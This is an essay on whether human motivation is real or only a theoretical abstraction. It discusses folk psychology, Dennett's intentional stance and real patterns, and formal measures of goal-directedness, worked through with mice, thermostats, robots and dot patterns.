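# Is motivation a real property of humans or only a theoretical abstraction applied to them?

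## What it would mean for motivation to be real

When a woman takes two buses across town to visit her brother and someone asks why, the ordinary answer is that she wanted to see him. That answer cites a motive, which is a particular motivation offered to explain an action. Motivation in general is whatever starts a person's behaviour and points it at one outcome rather than another, which psychologists call energizing and directing. To explain the trip, the woman's wish to see her brother must have both got her out of her flat and put her on the bus to his street instead of the one to the cinema.

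Psychology has used motives to explain behaviour since its beginnings. Researchers at first proposed them mostly for basic behaviour, such as a hunger drive for eating and a sex drive for mating. Later researchers added many more, including a need to belong, a desire for status and an achievement motive. Observers cannot see any of these directly. They see a woman board a bus and infer her motive. That inference might identify something she has, or it might only organize their account of what she does.

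### Belief and desire

Philosophers call the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's actions by their beliefs, desires and intentions "folk psychology". Some also use the name for a theory that they suppose lies behind the practice. A standard folk-psychological explanation combines a desire with a belief. The woman's desire alone would not have put her on that particular bus, because she also had to believe that it would take her to her brother. If she had thought he was away, she might have had the same desire but would have stayed at home or telephoned instead.

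Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, stated the rule behind such explanations. For any person x and any states of affairs p and q, if x desires that p, believes that p will hold if q does, and is able to bring q about, then x brings q about, "barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies". If x is the woman, p is her seeing her brother and q is her riding the bus, the trip follows. The clause about conflicting desires keeps a single failure from refuting the rule, because if she had stayed at home, one could always have answered that she wanted something else more.

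An explanation can have this form without mentioning a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) gives two examples from the psychologist Lee Ross: Jack bought the house because it was secluded, and Jill bought the house because she wanted privacy. Most people would say these give the same reason, although only the second mentions the buyer's state of mind. What an explanation stresses also depends on who gives it. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explaining their own acts tend to stress their beliefs, while onlookers tend to stress the agent's desires. For example, a man who writes to the mayor might say he thought the mayor would listen, while someone watching him might say he wanted to change the policy.

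Philosophers disagree about what desire consists of. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea. She will typically make some, find the thought of it pleasant, keep returning to that thought and judge that tea seems like a good idea. The most widely held theory treats only the tendency to act as essential. It holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The reference to belief excludes tics, since otherwise a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. But the definition still includes some cases that are not desires. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then incline him to serve that way. He fits the definition without wanting to double-fault.

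According to Pettit's *Desire* (1998), accounts that tie desire to action characterize desire by what it does together with belief and do not require any particular feeling. The woman could want to see her brother and feel nothing much on the bus.

### Three questions

The question of whether motivation is real combines at least three questions, and answering yes to one is consistent with answering no to another.

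Introspection may not settle whether people have states of wanting at all. Churchland argues that introspection applies concepts a person has already learned, and that certainty about one's own desires may be as misplaced as the ancients' certainty that they could see the sphere of the stars turning every day. If he is right about how introspection works, feeling sure that one has desires is weak evidence that they exist, though his comparison does not show that there are none.

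Even if people do want things, "motivation" could be a label for several kinds of state. Philosophers have grouped craving gin, preferring mangoes to peaches and having world conquest as a goal together as "pro attitudes", and they dispute whether these are fundamentally one mental state or many. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers argues that many of his colleagues confuse desires with goals. On his account, to desire something is to picture doing it or getting it as pleasant, with the pleasure being part of the picture. Other philosophers hold that judging something to be good can move a person who had no prior desire for it. The woman might have taken the bus because she missed her brother or because she thought a sister ought to visit, and these could be different kinds of state. That would not make motivation less real, just as jade is no less real for being two minerals.

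Another question is whether any fact settles which motive produced a given act. The woman was fond of her brother, but she was also bored and hoped to borrow some money. All three wants may be real even if no fact makes one of them, rather than the others, the cause of the trip. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, denies that there is any fact about how many desires a person has. He describes a dieter who feels an urge to eat a chocolate cake and also plans ways to avoid it. Schwitzgebel prefers to say that the dieter has a mixture of tendencies that do not all fall on one side, rather than two conflicting desires. If desires do not come in countable units, the question of which one was responsible may sometimes have no answer. A coarser question, such as whether the money made any difference, could still have one.

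If nobody wants anything, the other two questions lapse. If people do want things, both stay open.

### The positions

Realism about motivation is the view that motives are states people are in, whether or not anyone attributes motives to them. Timothy Schroeder holds a strong form of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identifies desires with mechanisms of reward-based learning, which he locates in the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system, and he thinks desires could exist without their familiar effects on action and feeling.

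Dispositionalists hold that to have a motive is to be disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) holds that having an attitude mainly means fitting, closely enough, the pattern that ordinary people regard as characteristic of it. He can agree with Schroeder that the woman wanted to see her brother even if nobody noticed, but they differ over what her wanting consists of.

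According to Daniel Dennett's mild realism, motives are real patterns in behaviour, and each motive need not match a separate part of the brain. An observer finds these patterns by taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

An instrumentalist attributes motives to people in order to predict what they will do, without claiming anything about their inner states. Peter Godfrey-Smith's view is at most partly instrumentalist. He treats folk psychology as a model built from elements such as beliefs and desires, which people sometimes use only to predict, such as when they work out what Fred will do when he finds the café closed, and sometimes to describe causes.

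Fictionalists think that talk of motives is not literally true but that people should keep it because it is useful. Demeter (2009) proposes a fictionalist account in *Folk Psychology Is Not a Metarepresentational Device*, arguing that such talk only appears to state facts about what goes on inside people.

Eliminativists believe that desires and beliefs belong to a false theory and do not exist. Churchland expects a completed neuroscience to displace folk psychology altogether, though he grants that people now predict one another with remarkable success.

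### Real and abstract

Something can be both real and abstract, so these views don't fit on a line from one to the other. Churchland points out that "desires that p" works much like "has a mass of n". Physicists describe a body's mass with a number, and they use the number in the law that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. Folk psychologists describe a person's desire with a proposition, such as that she sees her brother, and use the proposition in the rule about action. Numbers are abstract objects, but nobody concludes from this that bodies have no mass. Likewise, the fact that propositions are abstract is no reason to deny that desires are real. But the parallel doesn't show that the woman has any inner state for the proposition to describe.

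Schwitzgebel compares fitting a dispositional profile to having a certain approximate shape, as part of a complicated figure might. (Dennett's comparison is with centres of gravity.) Italy is roughly boot-shaped, and was before anyone drew a map of it, but the boot is not one of its parts. On this view, a motive could be a real feature of a person without being a component of one.

A property can be theoretical and still be real. The philosopher David Lewis treated the platitudes that everyone accepts about the mind as a theory, and took words such as "desire" to name whatever states play the parts that the theory describes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument, a mental state is the occupant of a certain causal role, and physiology shows that a certain neural state occupies that role, so the mental state is that neural state. On this view, an abstract description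 can refer to a physiological state. However, Lewis required that exactly one set of states fit the theory, so if nothing fits, or if two different sets fit equally well, the words name nothing under his definitions. He also relied on his own sense of what everyone believes about the mind, which researchers would have to investigate.

The contrast that matters is between attributions that something about the person makes true and attributions that nothing makes true.

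### Four tests

The positions lead to different expectations about particular cases, and four tests bring the differences out.

One test is whether attributing the motive improves on the best prediction available without it. Suppose John predicts that Betty will stop at a red traffic light. He may have reasoned that she wants to be safe, that she believes stopping is safest, and that people act on their desires in the light of their beliefs. Or he may simply know that most drivers stop at red lights. Daniel Hutto, who discusses the case, suspects the second. Likewise, if the woman visits her brother every Sunday, the neighbour can predict her visits about as well from that habit as from what she wants. The desire becomes useful when circumstances change. If the brother moves to another city, the neighbour can no longer rely on the Sunday habit, but knowing what she wants gives him some reason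 to expect her at the railway station. Passing this test does little to separate the positions, since even an eliminativist can accept that attributing motives improves prediction.

One test is whether a person has an inner state that rises and falls with this motive specifically, and not with everything else she is doing. It isn't enough that something in her brain differs when she behaves differently, since that is presumably always true. Schroeder's realism requires such a specific state, but Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism does not. Schwitzgebel imagines visitors from the star Beta Hydri who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, feel pleasure at the bargain and daydream about taking the molybdenum home. People on Earth would naturally conclude that the visitors value molybdenum over gold, while knowing nothing about what is inside them. Schwitzgebel readily calls an account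 like his "superficial", because it identifies an attitude with the surface pattern and not with whatever produces the pattern.

One test of whether a motive is a real state of a person is whether changing that state changes behaviour. A state can accompany a motive without affecting behaviour. A woman's pulse may quicken as she nears her brother's door, but a pill that slowed it would not make her turn back. The test relies on the interventionist account of causation, on which A causes B if changing A, with other causes held fixed, would change B. With motives, it can be hard to decide what to hold fixed. If someone could remove the woman's wish to see her brother, her affection for him might count as part of the wish or as one of the other causes. Until that is decided, it is unclear which experiment is being described.

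One test of whether a motive is real is whether careful observers with all the evidence would have to agree about it. The evidence here includes everything the person does and everything that happens in her brain, so ignorance cannot explain a disagreement. Dennett thinks such observers could still disagree. In a 1991 passage quoted by Demeter, he allows that two observers could attribute substantially different beliefs to one person, and even make different predictions, with "no deeper fact of the matter" to show which of them was right. Dennett takes both observers to have found real patterns, while Demeter takes the same possibility as a sign that they are not stating facts at all. Failing this test therefore leaves open the choice between mild realism and fictionalism. Agreement also needs careful interpretation. Demeter argues that observers already describe their evidence in the terms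 of folk psychology. To report that the woman "visited" her brother, when one saw only a woman going through a door, is already to credit her with a purpose. Two people may therefore agree about her motive because they learned the same way of describing her.

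## Thermostats, mice and the test of useful prediction

Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that if treating something as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range, then it has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense, and there is no further question about whether it really wants things. He was arguing against those who accept that attributing motives improves prediction but still doubt that anyone has motives.

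Dennett wanted beliefs to be as objective as a viral infection, although an observer could detect them only by making predictions and checking how well they turn out. This position falls between two other views of belief, and he extended it to desire. Some people think a person either has a belief or doesn't, as with a virus, and that an observer can only guess until someone looks inside her. Others think of belief as they would of style or talent, where the answer depends partly on what the observer is interested in.

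### Stances

Dennett described several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and knowledge of what the thing is made of, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction is no longer reliable, and predicting what the clock will do requires the physical stance.

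An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. She works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. She predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

Dennett gave rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to attribute to an agent. The observer should credit the agent with every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A woman who has lived in the same flat for years knows where the bus stops, though probably not how many panes of glass the shelter has. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone she had reason to trust. The basic desires are survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, procreation and entertainment, and the agent also wants whatever it thinks is the best means to these. Bizarre or self-destructive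 desires need a special explanation too. The observer first assumes that the agent is perfectly rational, then lowers that standard as the evidence requires.

An observer can apply these rules to a stranger who has not yet acted. This matters because someone who waits for the behaviour and then picks a motive to match can explain any behaviour.

### The lectern, the thermostat and the Martians

Dennett raised that difficulty himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If this is enough for having desires, then everything has them. Dennett replied that attributing these states to the lectern doesn't help an observer predict anything she couldn't predict before. She already knew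 that it would do nothing, and she chose the belief and desire to fit. In chess, by contrast, a player usually has many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones, so an opponent who assumes that he wants to win can rule out most of his moves before he makes one.

The thermostat is harder to dismiss, because one can predict its behavior by supposing that it wants the room at twenty degrees. Dennett granted it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but then argued that they have little content. A thermostat has no concept of heat, and an engineer could connect the same mechanism to other equipment to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So the most one can say is that it wants some quantity to be higher or lower and responds in a certain way when that quantity is not.

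He then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that recognizes shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the means to shop around for boiler fuel. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without it detecting the change. Eventually only one interpretation of its internal states is practical, and at that point he would say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He found no "magic moment" in the series at which belief begins. On his account, the difference between a person and a thermostat is enormous but is one of degree.

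The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that whether people have desires might depend on the observer. Suppose Martians could use physics to predict every human movement from the particles involved. They would not need to credit people with desires, just as a good engineer does not need to credit a thermostat with them. It seems to follow that people have desires only from the point of view of creatures too limited to do the physics.

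Dennett answered that these Martians would miss a real pattern. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, without seeing that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. He also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They listen as a Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, learns that someone is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and every touch of the brakes on the way, so the human's success would look like magic to him.

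The Martians show that an observer who ignores desires can lose general facts even if she gets every particular right. They do not show what produces those facts. Dennett separated the claim that behaviour has this pattern, which he thought beyond doubt, from the claim that the brain contains a matching pattern with a distinct state for each belief. He thought some version of the claim about the brain would prove correct, but he regarded it as an open empirical question. (Whether a pattern must also shorten the description of behaviour in order to count as real is a further matter.)

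### A robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a machine for which the intentional stance seems to work until someone reads its program. The robot rolls forward, sweeps a camera around and fires a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say it wants to eliminate blue objects.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. A machine that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector. The robot ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram every time it enters the room, and it would do so even if it had human-level intelligence in a side module and had been taught how holograms work. If someone fits its camera with a lens that turns yellow into blue, it doesn't resist or adjust, and it starts shooting at yellow things. Alexander compares revising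 the goal to fit these cases with overfitting a curve, since each exception only records another thing the robot did. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always chooses the outcome with the higher number, and nothing in the robot's program ranks outcomes.

*True Believers* predates the robot example by thirty years, but it suggests a reply. A person who hated blue might also fire at a hologram she took for a solid object, so one wasted shot is no evidence against a desire. The intentional stance allows for such mistakes by attributing a false belief. Teaching the robot about holograms should correct that belief, and an agent that wanted to destroy blue things would then shoot at the projector instead. The robot doesn't, so predictions based on the intentional stance fail where predictions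 based on its program succeed. By Dennett's standard, the robot therefore belongs near the thermostat, and changing its lens is much like wiring the thermostat to a water tank.

This reply implies that motives attributed from a narrow record may be wrong. Someone who had only seen the robot among solid blue objects would have predicted its behavior perfectly up to then and still been wrong about what it would do next. To pass the test, an attribution has to keep yielding correct predictions when circumstances change.

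In a comment under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai imagines a robot that behaves in the same way but does have a goal. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, counts every blue cell as bad, and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. It would also waste shots on the hologram, because its model does not include projectors. So the wasted shots alone do not show that a machine has no goal, and Alexander could rule one out only because he had written the program.

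### Block's table of answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block defended what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances even if only one of them was intelligent.

His example is a machine that converses by looking up its answers in a list. Its makers have stored a sensible reply for every course the conversation could take. Someone who assumed that the machine wanted to be helpful, or wanted to change the subject, could predict its remarks as well as they could predict a friend's, even though it only searches the list.

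Block needed a machine as extreme as the table of answers, whose replies never reveal how it works, because Dennett has a response to cruder ones. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone types that her father is afraid of everybody, it may reply by asking what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But the program rarely fools people for long if they set out to explore its limits, so Dennett can say that the intentional stance fails for it.

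Block allowed that a thinking thing could be built differently from a human. He imagined Martians who trade with people and write for their journals but have quite different psychological mechanisms, and he thought it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence. He claimed only that some mechanisms do not qualify. He was writing about intelligence, in the sense of thought or reason, rather than desire. But he found it plausible that intelligence consists in having beliefs, desires and other states that change one another in certain ways, so it would be odd to call his machine mindless and still say that it wanted to be helpful.

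Dennett did not discuss the machine in *True Believers*, but he noted there that small increases in what a system has to handle tend to multiply the internal complexity it needs, which engineers call combinatorial explosion. If a speaker can choose among a thousand remarks at each turn, a table covering ten turns needs about 10^30 entries. The brain is finite, compact and fast, so it must do something other than look up answers. Dennett could therefore say that a test of behaviour alone "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer".

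That is a good reason to think no person is a table of answers, but it does not settle what would be true of such a machine. Dennett wrote that being reliably predictable by the intentional strategy is all there is to being a true believer, which seems to commit him to saying the machine has beliefs and desires. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, offers a way to avoid that conclusion by arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, Block's example does not support psychologism. Anyone who thinks instead that the machine would speak exactly as a person does and still want nothing has to accept that wanting takes more than predictability.

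### Agents and devices

Some computer scientists have turned the intentional stance into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system from its behaviour alone. A "device" description lists how the system responds in each situation. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best available steps towards it. Each kind of description gives the observed behaviour some probability. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

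P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions, averaged over the possible goals, and D is its probability under the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions assumed its goal was one of the balloons, while the device descriptions determined its next move from what was in front of it and the direction of its last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was more than 900 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the device description was far more probable. The rule "turn right at a wall" covers the same behaviour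 as saying that the wall-follower wanted to avoid walls. However, avoiding walls was not on the list of goals, so the agent description could not include it.

The thermostat is a borderline case for the method, on what Orseau and colleagues call "the knife edge", because "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". The method favours describing the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as having a goal. That network only reacts to positions, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. By the same reasoning, the method would favour ascribing a goal to Block's machine, because its table is longer than any list of motives. The method favours short descriptions and does not test whether the mechanism is of the right kind, which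 was Block's whole concern.

### Nine turns out of ten

Suppose a mouse enters a corridor ten times, with cheese at one end, and turns towards the cheese nine times. An observer with no idea what the mouse wants gives each direction a probability of one half. She needs one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, to record each turn, or ten bits in total. A second observer supposes that the mouse wants cheese and expects it to turn that way 90 per cent of the time. She needs log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, for each turn towards the cheese and log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits, for the exception. Her total is about 4.7 bits, 5.3 fewer than the first observer needs.

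MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure that works in this way. They take a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and predict that the mouse will choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β stands for competence. At zero the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better option more and more reliably. They then pick the β that best predicts what the mouse did, and the score is the average improvement over chance:

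score = average of [ln(predicted probability of the choice) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of options. For the mouse that is right nine times in ten, the best β is ln 3 and the score is 0.37. (The natural logarithm gives different units, and 0.37 of them is about 0.53 bits.) A mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, one that is always right scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that turned away from the cheese nine times in ten would also score 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the result was an accident, and they note that a minus sign could mark avoidance.

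If the cheese was always on the left, "the mouse wants to reach the left wall" scores as well as "the mouse wants cheese". Moving the cheese would help distinguish the two hypotheses in a way that more trials of the same kind would not. Suppose the cheese is on the left five times and on the right five times, and the mouse makes one mistake, when the cheese is on the right. Recording the mouse's turns still takes 4.7 bits under the cheese hypothesis. But the mouse has turned left six times out of ten, so the best rule based on the left wall takes about 9.7 bits, hardly better than chance.

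The observer who used 90 per cent had the advantage of choosing that figure after seeing the record. Orseau and colleagues remove this advantage by averaging over all possible error rates. When the cheese is always on the left, the record then has a probability of 1/110, or 6.8 bits, whether the mouse is described as an agent that wants cheese or a device that turns left. As with the thermostat, neither description predicts better. When the cheese moves, the agent description predicts better, because an observer using the device description has to learn a separate response for each position, which lowers the record's probability to 1/180. But if the observer adds the left wall as a second possible goal and gives both goals equal weight, the probability under the agent description falls to 1/210, and the device description predicts better. The result changed only because the observer considered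 one more goal, although with ten trials the margins are small and a longer record would reduce the effect.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar dependence on the choice of variables. If a system's goals can be about its own actions, any perfectly regular system gets the highest possible score, so the lectern would again count as wanting to stay where it is. They therefore measure goals only over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. They also warn that a goal can predict well in familiar conditions just because it coincides with the true one, as the left wall did with the cheese, and they suggest that intervening on the situation might tell the two apart.

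### The maze without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such repairs will not be enough. They first imagine the mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is doing as well as possible. They conclude that the definition, unless qualified, makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

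This is a weak criticism of the formula. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant in a footnote that the mouse without cheese scores zero. They object that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. But zero is a sensible score, because assuming that the mouse has the goal does not improve predictions of its behaviour. The same applies to their example of a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, which they concede the proof may already cover.

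The empty maze exposes a limit of this approach. A starving mouse and one that has just eaten might wander through it in the same way and both score zero for cheese. Yet most people would say that only the starving mouse wants cheese. Likewise, a woman may want to see a brother she cannot reach. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean a lack of goal-directedness, which is hard to understand if having a goal is just being predictable by it. Dennett could answer that the two mice would act differently if someone put cheese in the maze. His test would then have to cover what an agent would do as well as what it does.

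A more serious objection concerns what Rajcic and Søgaard call granularity, meaning how finely to specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or something to stop its hunger? Would it still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow? If someone separated the protein from the rest, which part would it go to? Each of these goals may predict the mouse's recorded behavior equally well. An experimenter can settle some of the questions by offering cream cheese or delaying the meal, but she can always describe the goal more finely than her experiments have tested. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the measure treats the mouse as the only agent in its world. If two mice compete for the cheese, a mouse that walks away from it might be bluffing, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

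They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system and reveals no underlying property of the system. They are partly right. As the mouse's ten trials show, the score depends on which goals and variables the observer chose. But anyone who makes the same choices will calculate that the left-wall hypothesis needs 9.7 bits when the cheese moves. Dennett made the same distinction when he said that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, while the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective". The argument therefore counts against there being one correct score for each system, but it does not show that scores are matters of opinion.

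### Looking inside

When a person's behaviour fits two motives equally well, researchers may still be able to tell them apart by examining the brain. MacDermott and colleagues themselves expect that methods which examine a system's workings could sometimes identify its goals more reliably than behaviour can. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this, so their case against objective measurement does not rest only on the limits of behavioural evidence.

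Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to a thousand small artificial networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded and that many different arrangements can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about brains, because the networks only sorted points into two groups, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the kind of classifier they used may explain the result. In an earlier study, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) looked at internal activity instead of weights. They trained some language models on a signal from a single word in each passage and others on a signal from every word. A classifier could tell these models apart by their activity, even on a different set of problems. But models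 trained on different signals do not necessarily have different goals.

Many different arrangements can serve the same goal, but this is less of an obstacle with people than with machines in general, because human brains share a common plan. A researcher studying thirst needs a signature of it that works in humans, even if it wouldn't work in a robot. Ideally, she could also change that signature to see whether drinking changes with it.

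Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections applies fully to people. A mouse might search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow, and nothing inside it would specify cheese. Dennett had said something similar about the thermostat, whose state concerns a particular boiler only because it controls that boiler. Examining a brain might therefore show that the animal went down the corridor because of hunger rather than an attachment to the left wall, but not whether it wanted cheese or just food that smelled like cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, in which the brain appeared to track the animal's progress through a task without needing to represent the goal. They take this as a warning to anyone looking for goals in the head. But the researchers also found an inner state involved in pursuing goals, though not the one folk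 psychology would have led them to expect.

People can also say what they want, so we can often describe their desires more precisely than a mouse's. No observer could work out from behaviour alone that someone wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy. But Dennett thought speech also forces people to be more precise than their desires were. He imagined a customer ordering baked beans and the waiter asking how many. The customer can give a number, but he didn't want any particular number of beans before he was asked.

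Looking inside also requires a view about which inner differences matter. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) examined simple simulated creatures that had evolved to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. In 13 of 50 runs, they evolved to do this perfectly. Six of the 13 had networks with feedback, and the other seven had networks that passed signals in only one direction. "It tries to catch small blocks" describes all 13 equally well. Albantakis argues that only a network with feedback forms a unified thing for which a goal could mean anything, but she relies on integrated information theory, which defines a unified system by how its parts constrain one another. Someone who rejects that theory can accept the facts about the wiring and still see no difference in what the creatures want.

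## When a pattern in behaviour counts as real

An observer who assumes that a mouse wants cheese can record its turns in fewer bits than one who assumes nothing. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) treated this kind of saving as the test of whether a pattern is real. Most philosophers thought that beliefs and desires must either exist, like viruses, or not exist, like banshees, and he wanted a position in between. He argued that this position could well be right because a parallel one is demonstrably right about some simpler things, but he did not claim to prove it.

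### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and two critics objected for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought that centres of gravity were useful fictions, because the earth and the moon do not really attract each other as two points, although treating them that way is accurate enough for many calculations. Fred Dretske thought that centres of gravity were perfectly real, because the earth pulls on every part of the moon but the resultant force acts through a single point.

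Dennett replied that a centre of gravity is an abstract object, and that anyone can define as many abstract objects as they like. One example is the centre of population of the United States, the point with as many inhabitants to the north as to the south, and as many to the east as to the west. It is as precise as a centre of gravity. Another is "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. All these points have the same claim to exist as abstract objects. But physicists use centres of gravity to represent real forces, and nobody has a use for the sock centre. Dennett suggested that people have this difference in mind when they call some abstract objects real and others bogus.

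A motive can likewise be precisely defined but useless. A psychologist could define a "need for northward travel" as the share of a person's bus journeys that end north of where they began. This need could be measured exactly for every passenger, but it would probably explain nothing.

### Nine hundred dots

To make the idea of usefulness more exact, Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars, then added varying amounts of random noise to the frames. Frames A and C have 25 per cent noise, frame D has almost none, and frame F has so much that nobody could see any bars.

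Suppose someone wants to send one of these frames to a person who cannot see it. She can list the dots one by one, which takes 900 bits and works for any frame. Dennett called this list the bit map. She can also state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with that description.

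If noise flips a share p of the dots at random, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about

900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H, the binary entropy, measures how uncertain the receiver is about each dot. The sender also has to transmit the rule, which is short.

| Share of dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved, before paying for the rule |
|---|---|---|
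| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

At 25 per cent noise the bars are easy to see, but mentioning them shortens the message by less than a fifth. At 50 per cent the message gets slightly longer, because it has to include the rule for the bars, and listing the exceptions uses up all the space the rule saves.

The number of bits needed to specify the rule matters most when the record is short. Assuming that the mouse wanted cheese saved 5.3 bits over ten turns, which is enough to pick one hypothesis out of about 39. An observer choosing among more hypotheses than that would not yet have found a real pattern by this criterion. A hundred turns at the same rate would save 53 bits, far more than the observer would need to specify the rule.

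Dennett argued that sending a short name for a frame, such as the letter F, does not count as a shorter description, because the system of names has to cover every possible frame of 900 dots, and the names would then be as long as the bit map. The same argument rules out motives invented for a single act. If a woman boards the 2:10 bus, saying that she had an urge to board the 2:10 bus renames what she did without giving a shorter description of it.

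A pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. If someone rewrote a patterned frame of dots in hexadecimal, with one symbol for every four dots, most readers would think the result was random. Noticing a pattern can also depend on training. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are in random positions.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, gives a smaller example, the series 0110111001101110. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 bits to state and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12 if each error costs one bit. Repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying the series out takes 16, so he prefers the second rule. But repeating 01101110 twice also takes 8 bits and gets every digit right. That rule was not among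 his candidates, and the pattern was in the digits all the same. (Charging one bit per error is a simplification, since the receiver also has to learn where the errors are.)

An observer can show that a motive shortens the description of someone's behaviour. But she cannot in general prove that a stretch of behaviour has no pattern, because no procedure can find the length of the shortest description of every series.

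Observers can choose how much noise to accept. One person might bet on the next dot using a simple rule that is often wrong, while another uses a complicated rule that is wrong less often. If both do better than chance, both can get rich, and Dennett counts both patterns as real.

### The Game of Life

Dennett used the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life as an intermediate case between black bars and desires. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next tick. Otherwise it will be off.

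Three cells in a line switch between horizontal and vertical for ever. A five-cell arrangement called a glider regains its shape after four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal. A configuration called an eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Gliders are not part of the rule, and no cell ever moves. But someone who knows about gliders can predict which cells will be on without working out every cell, as long as no debris gets in the way.

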